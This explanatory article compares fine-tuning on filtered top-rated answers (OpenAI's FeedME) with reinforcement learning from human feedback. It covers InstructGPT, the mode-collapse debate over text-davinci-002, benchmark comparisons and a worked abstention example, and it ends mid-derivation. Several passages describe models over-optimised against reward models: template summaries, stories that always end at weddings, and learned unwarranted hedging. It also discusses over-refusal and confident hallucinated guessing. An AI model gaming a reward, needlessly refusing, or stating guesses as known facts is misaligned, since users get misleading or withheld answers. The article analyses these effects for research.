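# Fine-tuning on filtered good answers (FeedME) compared with learning from rewards

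## Two ways of training on human feedback

FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", was OpenAI's name for fine-tuning a language model on good answers only. Human labelers scored model outputs from 1 to 7. OpenAI kept the outputs that scored 7, added answers written by people, and trained the model to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the better-known alternative, turns human judgments into a reward and trains the model to increase that reward, so the model also learns from bad answers. Both methods start from a pretrained model and can use the same rated answers.

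### From next-token prediction to fine-tuning

A pretrained language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce text, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters until the documents in a huge corpus come out as probable as possible. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give the quantity to minimise, which for a single document is

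loss = − Σ log π(next token | all tokens before it)

where π stands for the model's probabilities and the sum runs over the document.

This formula doesn't refer to what a user wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. They asked the largest GPT-3 model, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more writing assignments. They chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior, but the output is a plausible continuation of a web page that opens with a writing assignment.

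Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same loss on a much smaller set of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers the model should learn to reproduce. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course that usually only the answer's tokens enter the loss, so the model learns to write answers, not prompts. If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.08 and a log-probability of about −2.5. A training step raises all three token probabilities slightly. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so other tokens must become slightly less likely, but the data doesn't mark any particular one of them as a mistake.

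Researchers in robotics and control had long called this kind of training behaviour cloning. For example, a program can learn to drive by copying a human driver's recorded steering. Chaudhari and colleagues similarly call SFT the "behaviorist" approach, because a model can learn to imitate good summaries without anyone defining what makes a summary good. The loss is computed the same way whether a person or a model wrote the answer.

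### The InstructGPT procedure

RLHF is meant to infer the standard by which people judge answers good, and to train the model on that standard. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines it as a combination of collecting feedback, modelling rewards and optimising the model. The three-step procedure of Ouyang and colleagues became its usual form.

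In the first step, a team of about 40 contractors wrote answers, called demonstrations, to prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. The researchers then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts and their demonstrations.

**Step 2: a reward model.** For each of about 33,000 other prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a language model whose output is a single number r for a prompt and an answer. For each pair the loss is

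loss = − log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. A difference of 0 means that a labeler is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a difference of 1 means that the better-scored answer wins about 73% of the time. The reward model is only as sure a guide as its teachers. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some of them predicted the choices of the others about 70% of the time.

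**Step 3: optimisation.** The model from step 1 now writes its own answers to about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. From each score the researchers subtracted a penalty for drift:

reward = r(answer) − β log [π_now(answer) / π_start(answer)]

with β set to 0.02. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs about 0.05 points of reward, and one that has become a million times as probable costs about 0.28. The penalty is there because the reward model is an approximation. Without it, training can find text that scores well and that no labeler would like.

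Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The model trained with SFT alone ranked between the two. For the final models, step 3 also mixed in some pretraining text to limit losses on standard benchmarks. One advantage of stopping at imitation is that it saves computation. At the largest size, step 3 took about twelve times as much as SFT, though both took little compared with pretraining.

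### One batch of ratings, two uses

Contractors first scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the answers to the prompt, so a single session produced the data needed for either method. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings and mentioned only in passing that one could try "simpler behavior cloning methods" on a subset of the comparisons.

Suppose a model has written four answers to the prompt "In which year did the astronomer Ole Rømer die?" (he died in 1710). The answers and scores here are invented.

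| Answer | Score | In filtered fine-tuning | In RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "1710." | 7 | Becomes a demonstration | Wins three comparisons |
| B: "I'm not certain, but early in the eighteenth century." | 5 | Discarded | Wins two, loses one |
| C: "1712." | 2 | Discarded | Wins one, loses two |
| D: "In 1698, of a fever he caught at sea." | 1 | Discarded | Loses three |

Filtered fine-tuning, the general name for methods like FeedME, trains a model to imitate only the answers that receive at least a set score. If the threshold is 7, answer A goes into the training set and its tokens become more probable. Answers B, C and D are left out, so the model can't learn that B was decent and D was terrible. If the labeler had also given B a 7, the training set would have included both "1710" and the hedge, with equal weight and no indication that one was better.

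RLHF trains the reward model on all six comparisons. A beats B, so a correct date should score higher than a hedge. B beats C, so the hedge should score higher than a precise date that is wrong. If the trained reward model gives the four answers scores of 2.0, 0.8, −0.9 and −1.9, it predicts that a labeler would choose B over C about 85% of the time. The reward model then scores new answers from the language model, and the language model is trained on those scores rather than directly on the four rated answers. This works only as far as the reward model generalises. If the language model now writes "1715", the reward model has to give a low score to a wrong date that no labeler ever saw.

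Rankings also lose information, because they don't record whether an answer was good enough. If the labeler had scored the same four answers 4, 3, 2 and 1, the six comparisons would have been identical, although none of the answers was good. The filter would have rejected all four, but it would also have discarded their order, which a ranking keeps.

The rating can also be automated. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), a reward model or a verifier (a program or model that checks an answer against a known correct one) selects which of the model's own samples to keep. Lambert describes the reward-model version as "just filtered supervised learning", typically with 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt. He compares keeping the best answer to each prompt with keeping the best answers overall. In his example of five prompts with four answers each, keeping the top five overall leaves two answers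 to one prompt and none to another. Prompts that the model handles badly can therefore drop out of training, as they can when answers must meet a fixed minimum score.

### PPO and GRPO

Step 3 needs an algorithm that uses rewards to change probabilities. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raises or lowers the probability of each sample according to its advantage, which is how much better or worse the sample did than a baseline predicted by a second trained network. PPO also clips the training objective, so that moving a probability more than about 20% from its value before the update does not improve the objective further. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

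*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which drops the second network. It instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and uses their average reward as the baseline. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), answers with rewards above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

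Both algorithms are on-policy, meaning they train on samples from the current model or a version a few updates old. Filtering usually happens once, before training starts. A comparison between RLHF and filtered fine-tuning can therefore mix two differences: whether training uses bad answers and how recent the samples are. A fair experiment has to separate them.

The reward in GRPO can also be cruder than a reward model's score. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a common version in which a verifier gives 1 to an answer that matches the reference and 0 to anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same 0 as an invented date. Learning from bad answers teaches a model to abstain only if the reward also scores abstaining higher than a wrong answer.

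### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a false statement given as if it were known, such as Rømer's fever at sea. In their measurements, Ouyang and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for material that a model makes up in tasks like summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the input. Abstention is an answer such as "I don't know" in place of a guess. Over-refusal is the mistake of abstaining on questions that the model could have answered correctly. A model is calibrated if its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

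Whether a model is right to abstain depends on what that model knows. A question counts as known if the model usually answers it correctly when sampled several times before training, and unknown otherwise. This sampling is a proxy, because nobody can directly observe what a model knows. Ouyang and colleagues note that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its "belief", which they could not infer, so they measured truthfulness instead.

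One of their tests, TruthfulQA, does bear on abstention. It has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers asked their models these questions first plainly, then with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. For the largest models, the table gives the percentage of answers that were true and the percentage that were both true and informative.

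| Model | True, plain prompt | True and informative, plain prompt | True, told to abstain if unsure | True and informative, told to abstain if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 24.2 |
| SFT | 51.5 | 27.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| PPO | 75.5 | 75.2 | 94.4 | 58.8 |
| PPO with pretraining text | 71.2 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

With the instruction, the SFT model gave true but uninformative replies to about 65% of the questions, and replies that were both true and informative to only about 21%. The PPO model gave far more useful replies and fewer false ones, though the instruction still lowered its share of true and informative replies by 16 points. This seems to be only weak evidence for learning from rewards. An automatic judge produced these figures, and according to the paper's acknowledgements, it overstated the gains of the PPO models. The PPO version trained with pretraining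 text also became less truthful when told to abstain. The table includes no model trained on filtered samples, since the SFT model learned only from human demonstrations.

Learning from rewards can also teach a model to sound uncertain when it has no good reason to be. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward humility, and the reward model learned to favor hedging.

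Filtering has a different risk, which the Rømer example shows. The model got the date right once in four attempts; the others were a hedge and two different wrong years. Anyone who saw all four would conclude that it was probably guessing. The filter keeps only "1710", so the resulting demonstration is identical to one from a model that gave the right year every time. What is lost when the bad answers are discarded, and does that include the model's grasp of what it knows?

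## OpenAI's FeedME models and their successor trained with reinforcement learning

In 2022 OpenAI offered its customers text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which it had trained with FeedME, and their successor, text-davinci-003, which it trained with PPO against a reward model. Anyone with an account could give the same prompt to a model fine-tuned on top-rated answers and to one that had also learned from worse answers. OpenAI published little about how it made these models, which limits what can be learned from the comparison. For most of that year, many people outside the company were also wrong about which method had produced the first two.

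### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI defined FeedME in late 2022 on a web page, "Model index for researchers", which it has since removed. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeats the definition, which specifies that the score of 7 out of 7 was for a sample's overall quality.

The index listed four FeedME models. OpenAI built text-davinci-001 on davinci, the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, and also released two smaller models, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001. It built the later text-davinci-002 (002 for short) on code-davinci-002, which it had trained on billions of lines of code as well as ordinary text. Ye and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 (003) as an improved version of 002.

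The definition doesn't give the number of rated samples or their share of the training set, which also includes human demonstrations. It also doesn't identify the models that wrote the samples. A commenter on the forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) quotes Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, as saying online that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from models that had only been through pretraining.

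How the earlier models were trained matters because supervised fine-tuning copies whatever is in the answers, including features that no labeler noticed. Suppose one of the earlier models had gone through RLHF and learned to open half its answers with the same stock phrase. If labelers didn't mind the phrase, about half of that model's samples with a score of 7 would contain it, and FeedME would pass it on to the new model. As the commenter pointed out, RLHF would then have shaped the habit and fine-tuning would only have "cloned" it. It is not known whether OpenAI used RLHF on the earlier models. It may equally have trained them on human demonstrations alone, or with earlier rounds of FeedME.

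Useful habits could be passed on in the same way. A model trained with rewards might have learned from its bad answers when to hedge, and its best samples would reflect some of what it learned, even in a training set that contains no bad answers. So 002 isn't a clear example of a model trained without any influence from bad answers.

### A FeedME model mistaken for an RLHF model

On 8 November 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by a researcher who writes under the name Janus. The original title ended with "due to RLHF". Janus used "mode collapse" to mean a model's drastic bias toward particular answers or patterns, and had found a good deal of it in text-davinci-002.

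In one test, Janus asked the model "are bugs real?" and sampled several answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. The answers were nearly identical, all stating that there is no one answer to this question, and the model often gave the next token a probability above 99%. The answers from davinci varied widely.

Janus also prompted the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. In a fair draw, each number would have a probability of about 1%. The probabilities from davinci were fairly even, though slightly higher for 42, while 002 strongly favored 97. When Janus reworded the request, the most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, 002 favored the highest number. Janus found one prompt that produced fairly even probabilities, an imitation of a Python programming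 session.

Raising the temperature evens out a model's probabilities, but it didn't undo the effect. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the answers started out close to the usual one and soon became nonsense. When Janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue from there, the text often returned to the same conclusion, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. Janus called such endings attractors.

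A model that gives most of the probability to a fair die's highest face is badly calibrated about dice, but concentrated probabilities aren't always a fault. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, gave the example of a yes-or-no question on which the model's probability of "yes" is 80%. Sampled repeatedly, a pretrained model would answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest of the time. An assistant is meant to answer "probably" every time, which puts nearly all of the probability on one answer but still conveys the right amount of doubt. Evaluating abstention therefore requires checking whether the model's usual wording fits the model's knowledge, which near-identical samples alone don't show.

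Janus suspected RLHF for two reasons. Pretraining pushes a model to spread its probabilities as widely as the data warrant, whereas training for reward favors whichever answer scores best. The attractors also looked like a product of training that judges whole outcomes. But on 19 November, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus reported hearing from "multiple credible sources" that OpenAI had not trained 002 with RLHF. Janus had discussed the model's odd behavior with dozens of people for months, and none had questioned the assumption that it was trained with RLHF.

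In a side note to its announcement of the InstructGPT models, OpenAI wrote that the versions it offered to customers used the same human feedback data as the research models but a "similar but slightly different" training method, which it would describe later. Forum users were still arguing in 2025 about whether OpenAI had been honest. One accused it of having lied for ten months of 2022, and another replied that the documentation was merely easy to misread. OpenAI did disclose in the side note that the methods differed, but not that the customer versions were trained without reinforcement learning.

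After the correction, Janus's observations were no longer evidence about RLHF. They showed that a model fine-tuned on good answers could collapse in this way. Janus still held that RLHF can cause collapse too, and cited two cases in which OpenAI researchers had optimised a model too hard against a reward model. One model wrote every summary to the same template, including misspellings. Janus heard about the other from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. That model was rewarded for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Neither model was trained with RLHF as a developer would normally run it, so both cases are weak evidence about the method's usual effects. If some of 002's training samples did come from RLHF models, the original title could still be partly right.

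*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), another post from Conjecture, repeats the tests on 003 and reports that the preference for 97 was gone. Over four prompts that asked for random numbers, the pretrained model's probabilities were not consistently more even than those of the fine-tuned models. The post suggests that the difference comes from RLHF's penalty for drift, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. It also argues that samples from RLHF models probably didn't cause 002's behavior, because 003 is an RLHF model and doesn't collapse. That inference is weak because OpenAI released 003 after 002, so 003 is unlikely to have generated any of 002's training samples, and the models that did generate them may have behaved differently.

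A commenter who had generated a lot of poetry with both models had the opposite impression, that 002 switched topics and verse forms easily while 003 kept producing greeting-card sentiment. The commenter suspected the measurement was at fault, because a model can have many plausible choices at each token and still arrive at the same place every time, as it did with the wedding parties, which it could reach by many routes. Measuring the probabilities of a single number would miss this. The evidence on 002 and 003 therefore conflicts, and it consists of a handful of prompts and one reader's taste. Later writing often drops the distinction between the methods. For example, *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, attributes the loss of variety to both RLHF and instruction tuning.

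### Measured differences between 002 and 003

Other tests compared the two models' performance. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 21 language-understanding datasets. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* covers classification, poetry and summaries. Scale sells labeled data and states in the article that it supplied OpenAI with human feedback for 003, so it had an interest in 003 doing well. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, had annotators rank news summaries written to a specific request, such as a timeline of what an article reports about the carmaker Ford.

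| Test | Source | 002 | 003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in laptop reviews, no examples in the prompt | Ye and colleagues | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| Laptop reviews with the opinion reversed, no examples | Ye and colleagues | 56.7% | 47.0% |
| Laptop reviews with the opinion reversed, three examples | Ye and colleagues | 56.7% | 59.1% |
| Sentiment in Yelp reviews, four examples | Scale | 91.6% | 87.2% |
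| Average length of a one-sentence summary | Scale | 23 words | 42 words |
| Overall quality of summaries written to a request (1 to 5) | Liu and colleagues | 2.34 | 3.24 |
| Summaries consistent with the facts of the article | Liu and colleagues | 64% | 71% |

Neither model consistently led on understanding tasks. Ye and colleagues conclude that 003 was about as good as 002 on most of them, but worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Elsewhere, they list 003 as the best of the six models at that comparison when the prompt contains no examples. They also used different samples on the larger datasets, testing 002 on 1,000 items and 003 on all of them. In Scale's test with four examples, the two models differed by 11 reviews out of 250. When Scale removed the examples, 003 scored more than 30% higher than 002, whereas 002 had a small lead on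 laptop reviews. Prompt wording seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

Ye and colleagues also compared 002 with code-davinci-002, the model OpenAI made it from. FeedME appears to have helped with judging whether sentences match and with working out what a pronoun refers to. On the other tasks, 002 matched code-davinci-002 or did worse, especially when the prompt contained examples. With three examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 scored 97% on laptop reviews and 002 scored about 85%, though the researchers tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 items.

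The differences in writing were clearer. Scale found that 003 could write rhyming verse on request, while 002 mostly failed to. Liu and colleagues had annotators rank five summaries for each of 100 requests, with 5 points for the best and 1 for the worst. The two models differed most in how well they avoided leaving out important information, where 002 scored 2.60 and 003 scored 3.70. Length may explain part of this, because Scale found that 003 wrote longer summaries, and Liu and colleagues' annotators preferred comprehensive summaries to concise ones. The gap in factual consistency, the measure closest to hallucination, was seven summaries in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance.

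None of these results isolates the effect of the training method. OpenAI wrote in its index that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so even models trained with the same method might have learned from different data, and the later model may have had better data. It also isn't clear which model PPO started from. If OpenAI applied it to 002, the comparison shows what reinforcement learning adds to a FeedME model. If OpenAI started again from a model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, the comparison is between two alternative training methods.

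Average scores may also fail to show a difference between the two methods. In a forum argument about ChatGPT in early 2023, one participant considered the gap between 002 and 003 modest and thought supervised training on good dialogues would have made ChatGPT about as successful. Another objected that accuracy on ordinary tasks reveals little about how a model behaves when users try to make it misbehave. In a separate comment, someone guessed that the two methods differ modestly in producing good responses and more in avoiding bad ones. That would be a natural consequence of learning from bad answers, but the commenter called the guess "pretty uninformed", and the comparisons in the table don't test it.

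### Whether FeedME counts as reinforcement learning

Commenters in another 2023 forum thread disagreed about whether FeedME counts as "RLHF". One complained that some people used the term only for PPO against a reward model, while others used it for any reinforcement learning in which people supply the reward, which would include FeedME. A second commenter found it odd to include FeedME because it is supervised training, which doesn't identify which steps led to a good result.

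The first commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that imitating human experts isn't reinforcement learning, but that repeatedly sampling from a model, having people rate the samples and training the model to imitate the best ones does push it toward high reward. This argument depends largely on the repetition, which OpenAI's definition of FeedME doesn't mention, although Leike's phrase "previously trained models" could include earlier FeedME models.

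The second commenter illustrated the problem of steps with three routes through an environment, pictured here as walks between rooms. One walk goes from room 2 to room 3 and finds a large reward. Another goes from room 1 to room 4 for a medium reward. The last goes from room 1 through room 2 to room 5 for a small reward. Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each step, can combine parts of these walks into the best plan from room 1, which is to go through room 2 to room 3, even though nobody has tried that route. Imitating the best complete walks can't produce this plan until someone happens to take the route. The first commenter accepted the example, but it doesn't separate FeedME from reinforcement learning as a whole, because REINFORCE, a simple reward-based algorithm related to PPO, has the same limitation.

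Another objection from the second commenter is more relevant to FeedME. In reinforcement learning, a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in behavior, because training keeps moving toward whatever scores highest. A filter with a fixed threshold treats all sufficiently good answers the same, so a model that imitates them never learns to do better than a typical one. The commenter acknowledged that if better answers are more likely to pass the filter, as they might be when human ratings are noisy, repeated rounds would gradually favor the best. The commenter suggested dropping the question of the name and asking separately whether a method trains on fresh samples, whether it credits individual steps and whether it converges on the single best behavior.

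### SuperHF: a FeedME-like model on known data

In reply to Janus's correction, a commenter argued that OpenAI's models could hardly settle such questions, because nobody outside the company knew their training data. Researchers would have to train several models by different methods on data they controlled. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) did something close to this with LLaMA-7B, a pretrained Meta model with about 7 billion parameters.

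The researchers made their own FeedME-like model by fine-tuning LLaMA on the answer a person had preferred in each of 49,516 pairs. This filter is looser than OpenAI's, since the better of two poor answers passes it. The pairs came from the data used to train the researchers' reward model, which, unlike the FeedME-like model, also learned from the rejected answers.

When Mukobi and colleagues then applied RLHF to this model, its average reward on held-out prompts rose only slightly. The model may already have learned from the preferred answers most of what it could learn from the reward, or PPO may have worked badly. PPO brought no improvement when applied to plain LLaMA, and across many different training settings, 37% of the RLHF runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward.

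Their own method, SuperHF, helps separate these explanations. It samples several answers to a prompt (16, for example), fine-tunes on the one the reward model scores highest, with a penalty for drift, and repeats with the updated model. Training was much steadier than with PPO, and about 85% of runs raised the reward. Yet SuperHF also brought only a marginal gain when it started from the FeedME-like model. PPO's instability therefore can't be the whole explanation, and fine-tuning on preferred answers had probably already achieved much of the available improvement, at least as this reward model measured it.

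SuperHF also avoids the problem of a fixed standard because it compares new answers with one another, so the standard rises as the model improves. Starting from a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 12,379 demonstrations, SuperHF reached a higher reward than RLHF, and Mukobi and colleagues report that it also left models better calibrated. It reached that reward by training only on the best of 16 answers to each prompt, which counts against the idea that a language model must train directly on its bad answers to do well by a reward. Bad answers still contributed indirectly, because the reward model that chose the best answers had learned from pairs in which one answer was worse.

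## A worked example of what filtering and rewards each do to a model's answers

Training only on good answers, as SuperHF does, pushes the model in the same direction on average as reinforcement learning if the samples come fresh from the current model and the reward is pass or fail. In practice, at least one of these conditions usually fails, and the two methods then push the model in different directions.

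### The two gradients

Write π(y) for the probability that a model gives the answer y to some prompt, and R(y) for that answer's reward. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. If R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, J is the pass rate. Training follows the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the gradients of the two methods side by side. Leaving out the drift penalty, they are

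fine-tuning: the average of ∇ log π(y) over the demonstrations

reinforcement learning: the average of R(y) ∇ log π(y) over the model's own samples

The second formula follows from J because ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ log π(y), and weighting by π(y) is the same as averaging over samples from the model.

When the demonstrations are the model's own passing samples, a failed sample adds nothing to the gradient under either method. Reinforcement learning multiplies its term by a reward of 0, and filtered fine-tuning leaves it out of the training set. The two gradients, summed over the same batch, are identical, and both point toward a higher pass rate. So a plain reinforcement-learning algorithm with rewards of 1 and 0 makes no more use of bad answers than a filter does.

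### A model that can answer or abstain

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model answers 70% of the time and abstains the other 30%, whatever the question. When it answers, it is right with probability p, which is 0.9 on known questions and 0.1 on unknown ones. A filter accepts every correct answer, rejects every wrong one and accepts an abstention with probability q. In each round, the model trains until its mix of answers and abstentions matches the mix that passed the filter. Each round uses new questions, so the model can learn a habit of answering or abstaining but can't memorise the facts, and p stays the same.

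Suppose q is 0.5, so half of the abstentions pass the filter. In 100 samples on known questions, the model answers 70 times, 63 of them correctly, and abstains 30 times. The filter keeps the 63 correct answers and 15 abstentions. Answers make up 81% of these 78 training samples, so fine-tuning raises the model's answer rate from 70% to 81%. On unknown questions, only 7 answers and 15 abstentions pass, so the rate falls to 32%.

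The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the answering share divided by the abstaining share:

new odds of answering = old odds × p/q

The odds of answering start at 7 to 3, or 2.33. On known questions, each round multiplies them by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so after two rounds they are 7.56, an answering share of 88%. On unknown questions, each round multiplies them by 0.2, so after two rounds the share is 9%. The next table gives the answering share for three values of q.

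| Abstentions accepted (q) | Questions | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | Known | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None (0) | Unknown | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half (0.5) | Known | 70% | 81% | 88% | over 99% |
| Half (0.5) | Unknown | 70% | 32% | 9% | under 1% |
| All (1) | Known | 70% | 68% | 65% | 45% |
| All (1) | Unknown | 70% | 19% | 2% | under 1% |

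If the filter accepts no abstentions, the training set contains only correct answers, including lucky guesses on unknown questions. The model learns to answer every question, and it gets nine in ten unknown questions wrong. If the filter accepts every abstention, it still rejects one in ten answers to known questions, so the model drifts toward abstaining on everything, though slowly on known questions.

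Between these extremes, the answering share rises when p is above q and falls when p is below it, so q, the acceptance rate for abstentions, works as a confidence threshold. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right would set q to 0.8. The model would then learn more slowly on known questions, because each round would multiply the odds by only 1.125.

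### The same lesson from rewards

The model could instead be trained with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, as some developers do with GRPO. These rewards are the acceptance rates 1, 0.5 and 0, doubled and then reduced by 1. Doubling every reward doubles the gradient without changing its direction. Subtracting the same number from every reward has no effect on average, as long as the samples come from the current model. The subtraction pushes down the probability of every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it, and these pushes cancel because the probabilities must still add up to one.

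The cancellation is easy to check on 100 samples for unknown questions. Training on a sample in which the model answered raises the log-odds of answering by 0.3, and training on an abstention lowers them by 0.7. Learning from rewards multiplies each of these changes by the sample's reward.

| Outcome | Samples | Total push from the filter (q = 0.5) | Total push from rewards (+1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
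| Correct answer | 7 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Wrong answer | 63 | 0 | −18.9 |
| Abstention | 30 | −10.5 | 0 |
| All | 100 | −8.4 | −16.8 |

The second total is exactly twice the first. On known questions, the totals are +8.4 and +16.8. But the two methods rely on different samples. Filtering moves the model toward abstaining because the 15 abstentions that pass outweigh 7 lucky answers, while under the rewards this push comes from 63 wrong answers and the abstentions contribute nothing.

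So filtering can also teach a model to abstain without using the discarded answers, as long as abstentions pass the filter less often than known answers but more often than unknown ones.

### What the model must already be able to tell

The example assumes that something inside the model differs between known and unknown questions, so that training can raise the answering share on one kind and lower it on the other. Without that difference, training can only adjust a single share for both kinds. If half the training questions are known, an answer is right 50% of the time on average, p/q is 1, and repeated filtering leaves the model answering 70% of both kinds. If 80% of the questions are known, the average is 74%, and the model drifts toward answering everything. Rewards don't prevent this, because answering then earns +0.48 on average, while abstaining earns 0.

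Both methods also depend on the model sometimes answering "I don't know" before training. A filter can't accept that answer if the model never writes it. Rewards can still make a wrong answer less likely, but the probability it loses goes mostly to other answers that were already likely, which may be other wrong dates if the model never abstains.

### Where the two methods part

FeedME's bar of 7/7 discards honest hedges along with inventions, as in the Rømer example. If labelers consistently rate abstentions just below the best answers, q is 0 and the model learns to guess, even though the ratings contain enough information to teach it not to. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) suggests sampling the training data in proportion to quality, which fixes this and is still ordinary fine-tuning. In effect, this method sets several bars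 and includes an answer once for every bar it clears. With a bar between each pair of neighbouring scores from 1 to 7, an answer rated 7 would appear six times, one rated 6 five times, and one rated 1 not at all.

With q at 0, only 7% of samples on an unknown question pass, so a batch of four contains no pass about three times in four, and filtering drops the question from that round. Rewards of 1 and 0 would be no better for such a batch, since every term in the gradient would be zero. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, GRPO could still learn from a batch of three wrong answers and one abstention, by making the abstention more likely and the wrong answers less likely. But if all four answers are wrong, which happens about 16% of the time, each reward equals the group's average and GRPO learns nothing either.

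The number of accepted answers the filter keeps per prompt also affects how much weight each prompt gets. Keeping every accepted answer gives each prompt the same weight as in the formula for J. If the filter keeps only one, the average gradient from a prompt is its reinforcement-learning gradient divided by its pass rate, which scales up a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 nine times as much as one with a rate of 0.9. This may be sensible for mathematics, but it can be harmful for abstention. In the example with q at 0, 16 samples contain at least one lucky answer on 69% of unknown questions, and each such answer enters the training set with the same weight as a reliable answer to a known question.

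Reinforcement-learning algorithms also differ from one another in how they weight prompts, so this difference doesn't cleanly separate filtering from reinforcement learning. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) cites a result by Davis and Recht that several popular algorithms, given pass/fail rewards, maximise a quantity that always rises with the pass rate, rather than the pass rate itself. The logarithm of the pass rate is one such quantity, and fine-tuning on one passing answer per prompt follows its gradient.

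The gradients are also equal only on average, and a real batch can be far from that average. In the example, subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the acceptance rates doesn't change the expected direction but makes individual batches much more reliable. To estimate the direction as well as learning from rewards with this baseline, filtering needs about 8 times as many samples on unknown questions and about 14 times as many on known ones. Part of this difference comes from accepting abstentions by a coin toss. Keeping all of them at half weight would reduce the factors to about 4 and 10, and the remaining difference comes from having no baseline.

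Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, measured something similar in simulated robot control. Their filter kept an action only if it seemed better than what the current model would do. It typically rejected more than half the data and sometimes 90%, so each training step relied on a small fraction of its batch. Many actions also had estimated values so close to the threshold that noise determined whether they were kept. A human rater wavering between 6 and 7 would presumably cause the same problem.

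Filtering can look worse than it is when it gets fewer samples than reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) disputes the common claim that only reinforcement learning generalises. Supervised fine-tuning could generalise better when it had a carefully mixed dataset and as many model samples as reinforcement learning.

### Samples drawn once

After one round of filtering with q at 0.5, the model answers 81% of the time on known questions and 32% of the time on unknown ones. Further training on the same data doesn't change these rates, because the model already matches the data. Reaching 88% and 9% would require fresh samples.

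Samples from a different model can do more damage, because the answers that pass the filter then depend on what that model knows. Suppose a stronger model answers a set of questions correctly 90% of the time and the model in training only 10%. If the stronger model abstains as often as in the example, 63 correct answers and 15 abstentions pass the filter. The weaker model then learns to answer about four times out of five on questions it usually gets wrong.

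Even with old samples, fine-tuning on passes keeps a formal link to reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg show that it maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. They build on older work in reinforcement learning, and the derivation is short. Let π_old be the model that wrote the samples. The expected reward of the current model π is

J = average over old samples of [π(y)/π_old(y)] R(y)

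The ratio, called an importance weight, corrects for the change of model. If the current model gives an answer twice as often as the old one did, each old copy of that answer counts double. The formula works only if the old model gave every answer at least occasionally.

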